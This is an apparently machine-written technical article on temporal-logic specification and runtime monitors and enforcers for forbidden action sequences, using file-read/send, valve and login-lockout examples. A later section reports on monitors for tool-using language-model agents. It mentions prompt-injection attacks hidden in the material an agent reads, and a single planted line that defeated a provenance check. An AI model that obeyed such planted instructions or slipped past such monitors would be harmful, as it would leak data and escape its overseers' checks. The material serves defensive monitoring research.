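# Temporal-logic specification and runtime monitoring of forbidden action sequences in learning controllers

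## Traces, temporal logic and monitors

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about order and time. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for verifying computer programs in 1977. In runtime monitoring, also known as runtime verification, a program called a monitor reads a system's actions one by one as it runs and reports whether a rule written in temporal logic is satisfied, violated or still undecided. A learning controller's choice of actions comes from training, so it has no line of code where a programmer could write the rule, and the rule has to go into a separate program.

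Many safety rules concern single actions and can be implemented with a list of permitted actions, but others concern sequences. For example, reading a confidential file and sending a message are each harmless alone, but if a program reads the file first, the message may carry the file's contents. The reverse order is safe because a message already sent cannot contain what the program read later. A list of permitted actions cannot separate the two orders, since both consist of the same actions, so the check must store information about earlier actions.

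Some rules also restrict the timing between actions. A minimum gap forbids one action until a given time or number of steps has passed since another. For example, a controller may have to wait three seconds after opening or closing a valve before switching it again. A deadline requires one action to occur within a given time after another.

A trace is the sequence of actions and observations a system has produced so far, or could produce in full. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes each step of a trace by the set of propositions that are true at that step, such as "the program reads a file". The examples below are simpler, with exactly one action per step. In the trace $c\,a\,c\,b$, the system performs $a$ at the second step and $b$ at the fourth, and $c$ stands for any other action. Most of the difficulties below arise because a monitor only ever has a finite trace, while LTL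 formulas describe infinite traces, which are the complete behaviour of a system that never stops.

### Temporal operators

LTL adds a few operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" ($\to$). A formula is true or false at each step of a trace.

| Operator | True at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always, $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{delete}$: the program never deletes anything |
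| next, $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at the following step | $\textit{open}\to\mathsf{X}\,\textit{close}$: if the valve opens now, it closes at the next step |
| eventually, $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step | $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{logout}$: the user logs out at some point |
| until, $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that | $\neg\textit{send}\,\mathsf{U}\,\textit{approve}$: no message goes out before an approval, and the approval does come |
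| previously, $\mathsf{Y}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ held at the step just before | $\textit{close}\to\mathsf{Y}\,\textit{open}$: the valve closes only right after opening |
| once, $\mathsf{P}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now or held at some earlier step | $\textit{send}\to\mathsf{P}\,\textit{approve}$: a message needs an approval at some time before it |
| since, $\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds now or held earlier, and $\varphi$ has held at every step after that | $\neg\textit{logout}\,\mathsf{S}\,\textit{login}$: the user logged in and has not logged out since |

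The first four operators concern the future, and the last three concern the past. Some monitoring tools let users type the past operators as plain words, such as "once" and "since" in *Reelay* (2026), for instance.

The rule "never $b$ after $a$" has a form in each direction:

$$\mathsf{G}(a\to\mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg b)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathsf{G}(b\to\neg\mathsf{P}\,a).$$

The future form requires that, whenever $a$ occurs, $b$ never occurs at a later step. The past form requires that, whenever $b$ occurs, no $a$ came before it. The same traces satisfy both, but the past form suits a monitor better because it refers only to events that have already happened by the time $b$ occurs. Past operators do not make LTL more expressive, but they can make a formula exponentially shorter.

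The rule "never $a$ twice" can be written $\mathsf{G}(a\to\neg\mathsf{Y}\,\mathsf{P}\,a)$, where $\mathsf{Y}$ ("previously") keeps an occurrence of $a$ from counting as its own predecessor. Bollig treats any formula beginning with $\mathsf{Y}$ as false at the first step. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, treat the first state as if it had lasted forever before monitoring began, so a monitor for this formula would raise an alarm if $a$ occurred in the first step.

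Specifying a minimum gap between actions requires a bounded version of "once". Bollig writes $\mathsf{P}^{\le D}\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ held at some time in the last $D$ steps", which abbreviates $\varphi\lor\mathsf{Y}\varphi\lor\dots\lor\mathsf{Y}^{D}\varphi$. The formula $\mathsf{G}(b\to\neg\mathsf{P}^{\le 3}a)$ forbids $b$ in the three steps after each $a$. The bound $D$ counts steps, whereas metric temporal logic (MTL) puts durations on the operators.

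### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows up in some finite trace that no continuation can repair. A liveness property is a rule that something must eventually happen, so that no finite trace can violate it. The formal versions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, who treat a property as a set $L$ of infinite traces. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ steps of an infinite trace $\sigma$, $\alpha$ for any finite trace and $\beta$ for any infinite continuation. Then

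$$L\text{ is safety if, for all }\sigma:\quad \sigma\notin L\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i\;\forall\beta\;\;\sigma_i\beta\notin L,$$

$$L\text{ is liveness if:}\quad \forall\alpha\;\exists\beta\;\;\alpha\beta\in L.$$

"Never $b$ after $a$" is a safety property, which means that a finite prefix of any violating trace is enough to prove the violation. The trace $c\,a\,c$ has not violated the property, but $c\,a\,c\,b$ has, and no later action can change that. Every infinite trace that violates the property contains a $b$ after an $a$, and the prefix ending at that $b$ proves the violation.

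No finite trace can violate the rule "every $a$ is eventually followed by $b$", or $\mathsf{G}(a\to\mathsf{F}\,b)$. After $a\,c\,c\,c$, the system can still supply the missing $b$ at the fifth step or any later one. The infinite trace $a\,c\,c\,c\dots$, in which $b$ never occurs, does violate the rule. Alpern and Schneider call rules of this shape "leads-to" properties and classify them as liveness.

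A rule that $b$ must eventually follow $a$ becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. If $b$ must follow within three steps of $a$, no continuation of the trace $a\,c\,c\,c$ can satisfy the rule, so a monitor can detect the violation. A monitor cannot detect a violation if the rule only requires $b$ to follow eventually.

Many rules combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "no $b$ until $a$" combines the safety property "no $b$ occurs before the first $a$" with the liveness property "$a$ occurs at some point".

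### From a formula to a monitor

A monitor receives a trace one action at a time, and rereading the whole history at each step is impractical. It can avoid this by using an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that moves from one state to another with each action it reads. The current state contains all the information the monitor needs about past actions.

One way to find the automaton's states is to work out, after each action, what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. For "never $b$ after $a$", this obligation starts as the whole rule, $\mathsf{G}(a\to\mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg b)$. Actions $b$ and $c$ leave it unchanged, but after an $a$ it simplifies to $\mathsf{G}\,\neg b$. A later $b$ makes it "false", which no continuation can satisfy. These three formulas are the automaton's three states.

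This method, formula progression, works for any LTL formula. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses a computer proof assistant to prove that the method gives exactly the right verdicts, provided the monitor can recognise every formula that is always true or always false. Practical tools often use simplifications that need less computation but delay some verdicts, and in bad cases the formulas still grow exponentially.

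Past formulas allow an even simpler monitor. Havelund and Roşu, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, used the fact that a monitor can compute the value of any past formula by looking only one step back. "Previously $\varphi$" takes the value that $\varphi$ had at the step before, while "once" and "since" combine values at the current step with their own value one step earlier:

$$(\mathsf{P}\,a)_t = a_t\lor(\mathsf{P}\,a)_{t-1},\qquad (\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi)_t=\psi_t\lor\big(\varphi_t\land(\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi)_{t-1}\big).$$

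Their generated monitors store two bits for each part of the formula, one for the current step and one for the previous step, however long the trace becomes. For "never $b$ after $a$", a single bit recording whether $a$ has happened would be enough.

What should a monitor output while the trace is unfinished? Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that two verdicts mislead. Their example comes from C++, where a program sets up certain objects in an unpredictable order before its main function starts. A thread (a parallel strand of the program) that starts too early may rely on locks that do not exist yet. The rule is $\neg\textit{spawn}\,\mathsf{U}\,\textit{init}$, no new thread before initialisation. Before either event has occurred, "true" would be premature and "false" would be a false alarm. They therefore define three verdicts on a finite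 trace $u$:

- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of $u$ satisfies the formula;
- violated, if no infinite continuation does;
- undecided, in all other cases.

A short trace shows how differently three rules about the same two actions behave.

| Trace so far | Never $b$ after $a$ | No $b$ until $a$ | Every $a$ eventually followed by $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | undecided | undecided | undecided |
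| $c\,a$ | undecided | satisfied | undecided |
| $c\,a\,c$ | undecided | satisfied | undecided |
| $c\,a\,c\,b$ | violated | satisfied | undecided |

A monitor can never declare "never $b$ after $a$" satisfied, because an $a$ followed by a $b$ may still occur. At best, it can report that no violation has occurred so far. For the rule in the last column, a monitor can never reach a final verdict because, as Amjad and colleagues point out, any finite trace has one continuation that satisfies such a rule and another that violates it. A monitor for this rule is useful only if the user accepts provisional verdicts that later actions may overturn.

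To build a three-verdict monitor from an arbitrary LTL formula $\varphi$, Bauer and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Translate $\varphi$ and its negation into two Büchi automata. These are automata for infinite traces, which accept a trace if some run on it passes through an accepting state infinitely often.
2. In each automaton, mark the states from which it can still accept some infinite continuation.
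3. Run both automata on the finite trace. If the automaton for $\varphi$ can reach no marked state, the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for $\neg\varphi$ can reach none, it is "satisfied". Otherwise it is "undecided".
4. Make both automata deterministic, so that each action leads to exactly one next state, then combine them and merge equivalent states.

The resulting monitor reports each violation or satisfaction at the earliest possible step. Its size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, and no construction avoids this in the worst case. This hardly matters for short rules. The monitor for the thread example has three states. For the rule "never yellow right after red" on a traffic light, the software library Spot generates a monitor with only two states, one for "the last light was red" and one for "it was not" (Spot's *Translating an LTL formula into a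 monitor* gives the code). This monitor detects a violation when its current state has no transition for the input.

A monitor with a model of the system can reach a verdict where it would otherwise stay undecided. Bollig describes a system that eventually produces either an error or a recovery signal, and never both. When the recovery signal arrives, a monitor with this model can report that "no error ever" is satisfied, whereas one without it must treat every continuation as possible and stays undecided.

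### Reporting and intervening

A monitor in the strict sense only reports. By the time it outputs "violated" for "never $b$ after $a$", $b$ has already happened. An enforcer is a monitor that can also stop the system or deny, replace, delay or insert actions. It must intercept each action after the controller chooses it and before it takes effect.

*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) lists four types of enforcer from the literature. Truncation automata stop the system, suppression automata drop actions, insertion automata add actions, and edit automata can both drop and add them. Truncation automata can enforce only safety properties, while edit automata can also enforce some liveness properties.

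A good enforcer is both sound and transparent. It is sound if everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves behaviour that already obeys the rule unchanged. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) points out that soundness alone is easy to achieve, since it puts no limit on how much the enforcer interferes. For the rule "never $b$ after $a$", an enforcer that blocks every action is sound but useless. A monitor that only reports is transparent but not sound. An enforcer that denies $b$ once $a$ has occurred, and lets everything else pass, is both sound and transparent.

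Soundness and transparency together do not settle how far an enforcer may alter a trace that was going to break the rule, an objection that *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) records from earlier work. An enforcer that denies the first forbidden $b$ and then shuts the whole system down is still sound. It is also still transparent, because transparency protects only behaviour that would have obeyed the rule anyway. For a controller that has to keep a pump or a heart running, how the enforcer alters a violating trace matters most.

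### Two kinds of learning controller

A reinforcement learner improves its choices by trial and error. At step $t$ it receives the state $s_t$ of its environment and picks an action $a_t$. The environment returns a numerical reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function. The learner's policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of $\sum_t\gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

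"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Rules about order, however, also depend on earlier actions. If the state does not record whether $a$ has happened, a policy that receives only the state cannot tell a permitted $b$ from a forbidden one. A penalty in the reward does not prohibit the forbidden sequence, since enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it, and a learner that explores will try the sequence before it learns to avoid it.

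A language-model agent also runs in a loop. An ordinary program gives the model a text containing instructions, the user's request and descriptions of tools, such as a function that reads a file. The model produces either an answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The program runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. Here the trace is the sequence of tool calls and their results. Because the model only writes text, an enforcer can check each call before the program executes it. An instruction in the text, such as "do not send messages after reading files", may influence the model but doesn't guarantee compliance.

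Model checking can verify a conventional design before it runs by checking every possible execution of the system against a formula. It needs an exact model of the system, and Bauer and colleagues note that the number of states often becomes infeasibly large. Trained policies make both problems worse. A neural network computes its choices from many numerical weights that no one can read as rules, its inputs may be camera images or arbitrary text, and its environment may include people and websites for which no faithful model exists. Retraining also changes the policy, so the check must be repeated.

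A runtime check is much easier because it only has to determine whether one trace obeys the rule. It needs the actions but no knowledge of what produced them, which is why Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, calls runtime verification a black-box technique and model checking a white-box one. The same monitor can therefore check a neural network, its retrained successor or a hand-written program. However, Havelund and Roşu state explicitly that examining single traces cannot prove a system correct. An enforcer with no model of the environment also cannot detect when an action it allows now will make a violation unavoidable later. Shields, which are enforcers that engineers compute in advance from a rule and a model of the environment, address this problem but reintroduce some of the modelling that runtime checks avoid.

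## A program that must not send messages after reading a file

Schneider asked in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes only the steps a program has taken so far and can intervene only by terminating the program. His first example is "no Send after FileRead", a rule for mobile code such as a Java program that a computer downloads and runs without trusting its author. The rule is an instance of "never $b$ after $a$" and can be written as $\mathsf{G}(\textit{send}\to\neg\mathsf{P}\,\textit{read})$.

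### The two-state automaton

Schneider writes such rules as security automata, which reject a trace as soon as they have no transition for the next action, so they need no separate state for violations. The automaton for this rule has two states, the start state $q_{nfr}$ ("no file read") and $q_{fr}$ ("file read").

| Current state | Next action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| $q_{nfr}$ | anything except FileRead | $q_{nfr}$ |
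| $q_{nfr}$ | FileRead | $q_{fr}$ |
| $q_{fr}$ | anything except Send | $q_{fr}$ |
| $q_{fr}$ | Send | none |

The monitor runs this automaton alongside the program and passes it each step that the program is about to take. If the automaton has a transition, the program performs the step. Otherwise the monitor terminates the program. The following trace is allowed, because its only message goes out before the first read:

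$$q_{nfr}\xrightarrow{\;\text{Send}\;}q_{nfr}\xrightarrow{\;\text{FileRead}\;}q_{fr}\xrightarrow{\;\text{Compute}\;}q_{fr}\xrightarrow{\;\text{FileRead}\;}q_{fr}$$

If the program tries to send a second message instead of reading a second file, the automaton is in $q_{fr}$, which has no transition for Send, so the program terminates before sending the message.

Enforcing this policy depends on recognising every Send and every FileRead. The definition of Send must cover every way the program can send a message. There may be many, including some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", as Schneider puts it. The program must also be unable to overwrite the monitor's state. Schneider and Úlfar Erlingsson built prototypes for Intel processors and the Java virtual machine. These insert the automaton into the program's object code and keep its state in variables that only the inserted code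 can access.

### Why termination enforces only safety properties

Schneider defines a security policy broadly, as a predicate $P$ on the set $\Pi$ of all executions a program could produce. He then derives three conditions that $P$ must meet for a monitor of this kind to enforce it. Below, $\hat P$ is a test on single executions, $\sigma$ is any execution, $\sigma_i$ is its first $i$ steps, $\alpha$ is a finite execution and $\beta$ is any continuation.

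1. The policy judges each execution by itself: $P(\Pi)\Leftrightarrow\forall\sigma\in\Pi:\hat P(\sigma)$. The monitor observes one execution and cannot compare it with others that the program might have produced.
2. No continuation redeems a rejected prefix: $\neg\hat P(\alpha)\Rightarrow\forall\beta:\neg\hat P(\alpha\beta)$. The program might stop right after $\alpha$, so the monitor cannot let $\alpha$ pass in the hope of a better ending.
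3. Every rejection comes after finitely many steps: $\neg\hat P(\sigma)\Rightarrow\exists i:\neg\hat P(\sigma_i)$. The monitor has to terminate the program at some particular step.

Any policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. If an execution $\sigma$ violates the policy, some finite prefix of $\sigma$ already violates it (condition 3), and so does every continuation of that prefix (condition 2). This is the definition of safety, so a monitor that can only observe the past and terminate the program can enforce only safety properties.

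The conditions exclude some important policies. One is the absence of information flow, which fails condition 1. If a program reads a file and then sends the digit 0, the message reveals something about the contents if the program would have sent 1 for a different file, but nothing if it sends 0 whatever the file contains. The single execution looks the same in both cases. The conditions also exclude a guarantee that a customer who pays will receive the service. Schneider's automaton for this case can forbid a seller who has been paid from doing anything except serve the customer, but the seller can still stop and do nothing.

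Schneider notes that no such monitor can enforce some safety properties, such as those that can be violated simply because time passes. Other safety properties require unlimited memory to enforce, such as a rule that a variable always equals the sum of all its earlier values, although Schneider expects real policies to need little memory.

Several monitors on the same program enforce all of their rules, because the program can take a step only if every automaton has a transition for it. An engineer can therefore write a small automaton for each rule instead of a large one for all of them. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces any weaker rule that follows from it, but it terminates some executions that the weaker rule allows.

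### Dropping and adding actions

Terminating a program is a drastic response to one forbidden message. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats truncation, suppression, insertion and edit automata as machines that transform the stream of actions a program attempts, such as FileRead, Send, CloseFile.

| Enforcer | Powers | A possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | pass an action or halt the program | FileRead, then halt |
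| Suppression automaton | also drop single actions | FileRead, CloseFile |
| Insertion automaton | halt or add actions, but not drop one and continue | FileRead, an inserted CloseFile, then halt |
| Edit automaton | halt, drop and add actions | FileRead, an inserted warning, CloseFile |

All four outputs obey the rule. They differ in whether the program keeps running and whether the file ends up closed.

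The extra powers do not always make more rules enforceable. Ligatti and colleagues prove that all four kinds of enforcer enforce exactly the safety properties when the program may attempt any sequence of actions and the enforcer must pass each action of a compliant trace before it considers the next. This is because any other rule has some bad prefix with a good continuation. The enforcer would have to alter the prefix in case the program stops there, and leave it unaltered in case the good continuation follows.

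The four kinds of automaton differ in which policies they can enforce once the enforcer may replace a compliant trace with a different one that has the same effect. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a system that requires users to log in with authentication, where an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated login alone. A suppression automaton can enforce this policy by dropping the unauthenticated login. If an authenticated login follows, the output is equivalent to the input, and if none follows, the automaton has let nothing forbidden through. A truncation automaton cannot enforce the policy, because letting the first login through may lead to a violation and halting may cut off a valid trace. An insertion automaton cannot enforce it either, because if it adds an authenticated login, the program might then perform its own,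 and in this system two authenticated logins are not equivalent to one.

Other policies can be enforced by insertion but not by suppression. For example, suppose a cable-car passenger must show a ticket before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. An insertion automaton can add a ticket-showing action whenever someone boards without having shown a ticket. A suppression automaton must either allow the boarding, though the passenger may never show a ticket, or suppress it, though the passenger may have been about to show one.

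Edit automata can enforce any property of finite traces in this looser sense. The general construction holds back every action until the whole trace so far obeys the rule, and then releases the actions it has held. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the construction can suppress valid actions that follow a violation. *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* (Bielova and Massacci, 2008) compares the construction with an automaton that Ligatti and colleagues wrote by hand for a market where buyers must pay for the apples they take. When a buyer takes one apple, browses, pays for two apples and takes two, the handwritten automaton issues a warning and completes the purchase of two apples. The constructed automaton outputs nothing, because it releases only the longest valid prefix.

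The same construction would be a poor choice for "no Send after FileRead". Once the program attempts the forbidden Send, no continuation of its trace obeys the rule, so the automaton would hold back every later action forever and would in effect be a truncation automaton.

### Actions that a monitor cannot hold back

Many actions cannot be postponed while a monitor decides whether to allow them. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) quotes their example of email. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, observe what the program does with it, and only then decide whether to send the email. It also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have.

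Khoury and Hallé therefore assign powers to each action separately instead of to the monitor as a whole. A monitor may be able to insert and block some actions (opening a file), only insert others (an extra delay before answering a request), only block others (sending an email or decrypting a file), and only observe the rest. Khoury and Hallé then characterise the rules a monitor can enforce under any such assignment. Giving a monitor more power over an action never makes an enforceable rule unenforceable. If a monitor can only observe, the only rule it can enforce is the trivial one that every trace satisfies.

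For the file-reading program, the monitor must be able to block Send but only needs to observe FileRead. Blocking reads instead does not work, because a monitor that refused every read to enforce the rule would also interfere with programs that read a file and never send anything.

Language-model agents often raise the same problem as the email example, since a tool call may move money or contact another person. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that must allow, block or replace each call before it takes effect and cannot hold it for later. Such a gate can again enforce only safety properties, even though it can replace calls. Ray's example of a rule it cannot enforce is that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton enforces this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate cannot retract a payment it has allowed, and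 if it blocks the payment, it disrupts an agent that was about to confirm.

### Keeping a compromised controller running

Halting the program can itself be dangerous in industrial plants, so the power to insert actions matters more there. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2020) applies edit automata to programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. In each scan cycle, the controller reads its sensors, runs its code and sends commands. Malware may have altered that code, so the edit automaton runs on a separate device with no internet or USB access, and all of the controller's commands pass through it.

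Their example is a water-treatment plant in which one controller asks another to open or close a valve between two tanks. Rapid switching wears out the valve, so within three consecutive scan cycles the rule allows requests to open or requests to close, but not both. The automaton drops any action that does not fit the rule. If the controller reaches the end of its cycle with required actions missing, the automaton inserts a safe sequence of actions to complete the cycle. Lanotte and colleagues prove that this method is sound and transparent, and that an algorithm can build the automaton in time proportional to the size of the rule times the number of possible actions. They assume that the malware does not delay the scan cycle and that the sensors report correctly. For the later *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, the same three researchers ran enforcers on separate chips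 and tested them against five kinds of malware. The controllers ran on Raspberry Pi computers, and the plant was simulated.

### The cost of storing one bit

After the first FileRead, Schneider's automaton blocks every later message. Its state records only that a read took place, so it blocks messages whether the file held passwords or a public manual, even if they have nothing to do with the file. Schneider acknowledges that a monitor meant to prevent leaks has to enforce a stricter rule than the absence of information flow, and so blocks some harmless executions.

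A monitor that stores more state can block fewer harmless messages. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that stores a label for each file, such as "public" or "sensitive". In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive list of servers over the report, and then repeats the upload with exactly the same command. Tether allows the first upload but denies the second, because the copy changed the report's label to "sensitive". It would still allow the agent to upload another public file, which the two-state automaton would block.

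Tether also addresses the difficulty of recognising every Send. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's calls to the operating system, and intercepts its network requests. The changes and requests take effect only if the policy permits everything the command did. Sistla and colleagues tested one policy on two benchmarks of coding agents. The policy stopped every attack that Tether could trace, and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. These figures exclude attacks through databases or background programs, and attacks that break no rule about data flow.

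Tether still tracks data coarsely in some cases. When a script reads one file and writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them, even if none did. And if the agent reads a sensitive file, Tether permanently marks the agent's working memory as sensitive, so every file the agent writes afterwards is marked sensitive too.

A more precise rule also needs a trace that records the relevant history. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads. Five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for some type of risky action, flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs, including 79.2% of those on banking tasks. The recordings contain no approvals, so the monitor flagged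 every action of a risky type.

Rules that checked where the details of a payment came from separated attacks from harmless runs better, but they relied on text that an attacker could influence. Kekatos and colleagues found that one planted line defeated a simple check of this kind on 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by accepting a detail only if it came from the specific lookup that was supposed to supply it, which did not reduce detection or add false alarms.

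## A login that must wait after a failed attempt

Many systems refuse logins for a short time after a wrong password, to slow down anyone who is guessing. This rule is a minimum gap, and to enforce it a program has to deal with time, which it can measure but cannot stop. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, compare it with a deadline of the same length:

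- $P_1$: after a *fail*, no *login* may occur for at least 3 time units.
- $P_2$: after a *request*, a *deliver* must occur within 3 time units, unless the system stops in the meantime.

Both are safety properties. An enforcer that can only deny actions or terminate the system can enforce $P_1$ but not $P_2$.

A fifth action, *tick*, signals to the enforcer that one time unit has passed. Any number of other actions may occur between two ticks. Every infinite trace contains infinitely many ticks, because time does not stop.

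Basin and colleagues divide actions into controllable ones, which the enforcer can prevent, and observable-only ones, which it can observe but not prevent. A *tick* is observable-only, and so is a *fail*, since an enforcer that could prevent failures would not need $P_1$. The other three actions are controllable. Administrative actions are often observable-only too. For example, a subsystem may observe that an administrator has given a user a new role and use that role in its own decisions, but it cannot block the change.

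### Metric temporal logic

LTL can express the order of *fail* and *login* but has no notion of duration. Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Ron Koymans proposed in 1990, attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. Every step $i$ of a trace now carries a timestamp $t_i$. Timestamps never decrease, and in an infinite trace they eventually pass every number. The bounded operators then have these meanings:

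- $\mathsf{F}_{\le 3}\,\varphi$ is true at step $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at some step $j\ge i$ with $t_j-t_i\le 3$.
- $\mathsf{G}_{\le 3}\,\varphi$ is true at step $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at every step $j\ge i$ with $t_j-t_i\le 3$.
- $\mathsf{P}_{\le 3}\,\varphi$ is true at step $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at some step $j\le i$ with $t_i-t_j\le 3$.

The subscript bounds time, unlike the superscript in $\mathsf{P}^{\le 3}$, which counts steps. The two policies become

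$$P_1:\ \mathsf{G}(\textit{fail}\to\mathsf{G}_{\le 3}\,\neg\textit{login}),\qquad P_2:\ \mathsf{G}\big(\textit{request}\to\mathsf{F}_{\le 3}(\textit{deliver}\lor\neg\mathsf{X}\,\textit{true})\big).$$

The part $\neg\mathsf{X}\,\textit{true}$ holds only at the last step of a finite trace, where no next step exists, so it covers the exception for a system that stops. $P_1$ also has a past form, $\mathsf{G}(\textit{login}\to\neg\mathsf{P}_{\le 3}\,\textit{fail})$.

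Basin and colleagues use whole numbers as timestamps because no real clock has unlimited precision. This choice affects exactly when the gap ends.

### Three ticks or four

An automaton for $P_1$ needs five states. In the state *free*, logins may proceed. The states $w_0$ to $w_3$ record that zero to three ticks have passed since the last failure, and none of them has a transition for *login*. With three ticks between failure and login, the automaton rejects the login:

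$$\textit{free}\xrightarrow{\text{fail}}w_0\xrightarrow{\text{tick}}w_1\xrightarrow{\text{tick}}w_2\xrightarrow{\text{tick}}w_3\xrightarrow{\text{login}}\text{none}$$

With four ticks, it accepts the login:

$$\textit{free}\xrightarrow{\text{fail}}w_0\xrightarrow{\text{tick}}w_1\xrightarrow{\text{tick}}w_2\xrightarrow{\text{tick}}w_3\xrightarrow{\text{tick}}\textit{free}\xrightarrow{\text{login}}\textit{free}$$

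A further *fail* leads back to $w_0$ from any state, so the count always starts from the most recent failure.

A required gap of 3 time units forbids a login when only three ticks have passed since the failure, because actions fall between ticks. If ticks arrive at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, a failure at 0.9 and a login at 3.1 have three ticks between them but are only 2.2 time units apart. In general, two actions with $n$ ticks between them are more than $n-1$ and less than $n+1$ units apart. Three ticks therefore guarantee a gap of more than two units, not three, and four is the smallest number that guarantees three.

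The drawback is that the enforcer denies some logins that come after a long enough wait. A failure at 0.1 and a login at 3.9 also have three ticks between them, although 3.8 units have passed.

$P_2$ has the same threshold, since a violation needs more than three ticks without a *deliver*, but here the rounding makes the policy more lenient. A request at 0.1 and a delivery at 3.9 satisfy it, although they are 3.8 units apart. Counting in whole ticks therefore makes a minimum gap stricter than its wording and a deadline looser. An engineer who needs a true limit of 3 units on deliveries has to set the bound to 2.

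### The size of a three-second gap

A faster clock reduces the rounding error. If the clock ticks 1,000 times a second, a three-second gap forbids a login when 3,000 or fewer ticks have passed since the failure, and the enforcer never denies a login that has waited 3.001 seconds. However, some ways of writing the gap get longer in proportion to the number of ticks.

One way uses nested "next" operators. If the system takes exactly one step per tick, plain LTL can express $P_1$ as

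$$\mathsf{G}\big(\textit{fail}\to\neg\textit{login}\land\mathsf{X}(\neg\textit{login}\land\mathsf{X}(\neg\textit{login}\land\mathsf{X}\,\neg\textit{login}))\big).$$

Each tick takes one $\mathsf{X}$, so the nested formula needs 3,000 of them with the faster clock. An unnested chain, $\neg\textit{login}\land\mathsf{X}\neg\textit{login}\land\mathsf{X}\mathsf{X}\neg\textit{login}\dots$, would need $1+2+\dots+3000=4{,}501{,}500$ of them.

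When any number of actions can occur between ticks, "next" alone cannot find the next tick, and each level also needs an "until". Let

$$A_0=\neg\textit{login}\;\mathsf{U}\;\textit{tick},\qquad A_k=\neg\textit{login}\;\mathsf{U}\;(\textit{tick}\land\mathsf{X}\,A_{k-1}).$$

Then $\mathsf{G}(\textit{fail}\to A_3)$ forbids logins until the fourth tick. This is a simplified form of the translation from metric to plain temporal logic that Basin and colleagues use in their proofs.

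The tick-counting automaton has one state for *free* and one for each forbidden number of ticks, including zero. It grows from 5 states to 3,002.

The enforcer can use a clock variable $x$, which it sets to 0 at each *fail* and increases by 1 at each *tick*. It permits a *login* only if $x>3$, so it can stop counting at 4. The variable takes as many values as the automaton has states, but a computer stores it in a few bits. The program has the same length for every gap, because only the constant changes.

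| Form of the gap | What grows | 3 ticks | 3,000 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested "next" | "next" operators | 3 | 3,000 |
| Tick-counting automaton | states | 5 | 3,002 |
| Clock variable | bits for the variable | 3 | 12 |
| MTL formula | bits for the bound | 2 | 12 |

The MTL formula is about as compact as the clock, but its bounds must be constants, so it cannot express a common kind of lockout in which the waiting time doubles with every failure. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) addresses the same limit in a driving simulation, where a verifier must decide each request by a deadline that depends on data in the request. The software computes the deadline when the request arrives and stores it in the recorded event, so the monitor only has to compare numbers. A growing lockout could work the same way if each *fail* event included the earliest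 time of the next permitted login.

### Why only the gap is enforceable

Basin and colleagues call a policy enforceable if some program can decide, from the trace so far and the next action, whether to accept that action. The program must meet four conditions:

1. It always reaches a decision.
2. After any trace it has accepted, it also accepts every observable-only action that can come next.
3. The traces it lets through are exactly those that obey the policy, so it is both sound and transparent.
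4. It accepts the empty trace, so the system may start.

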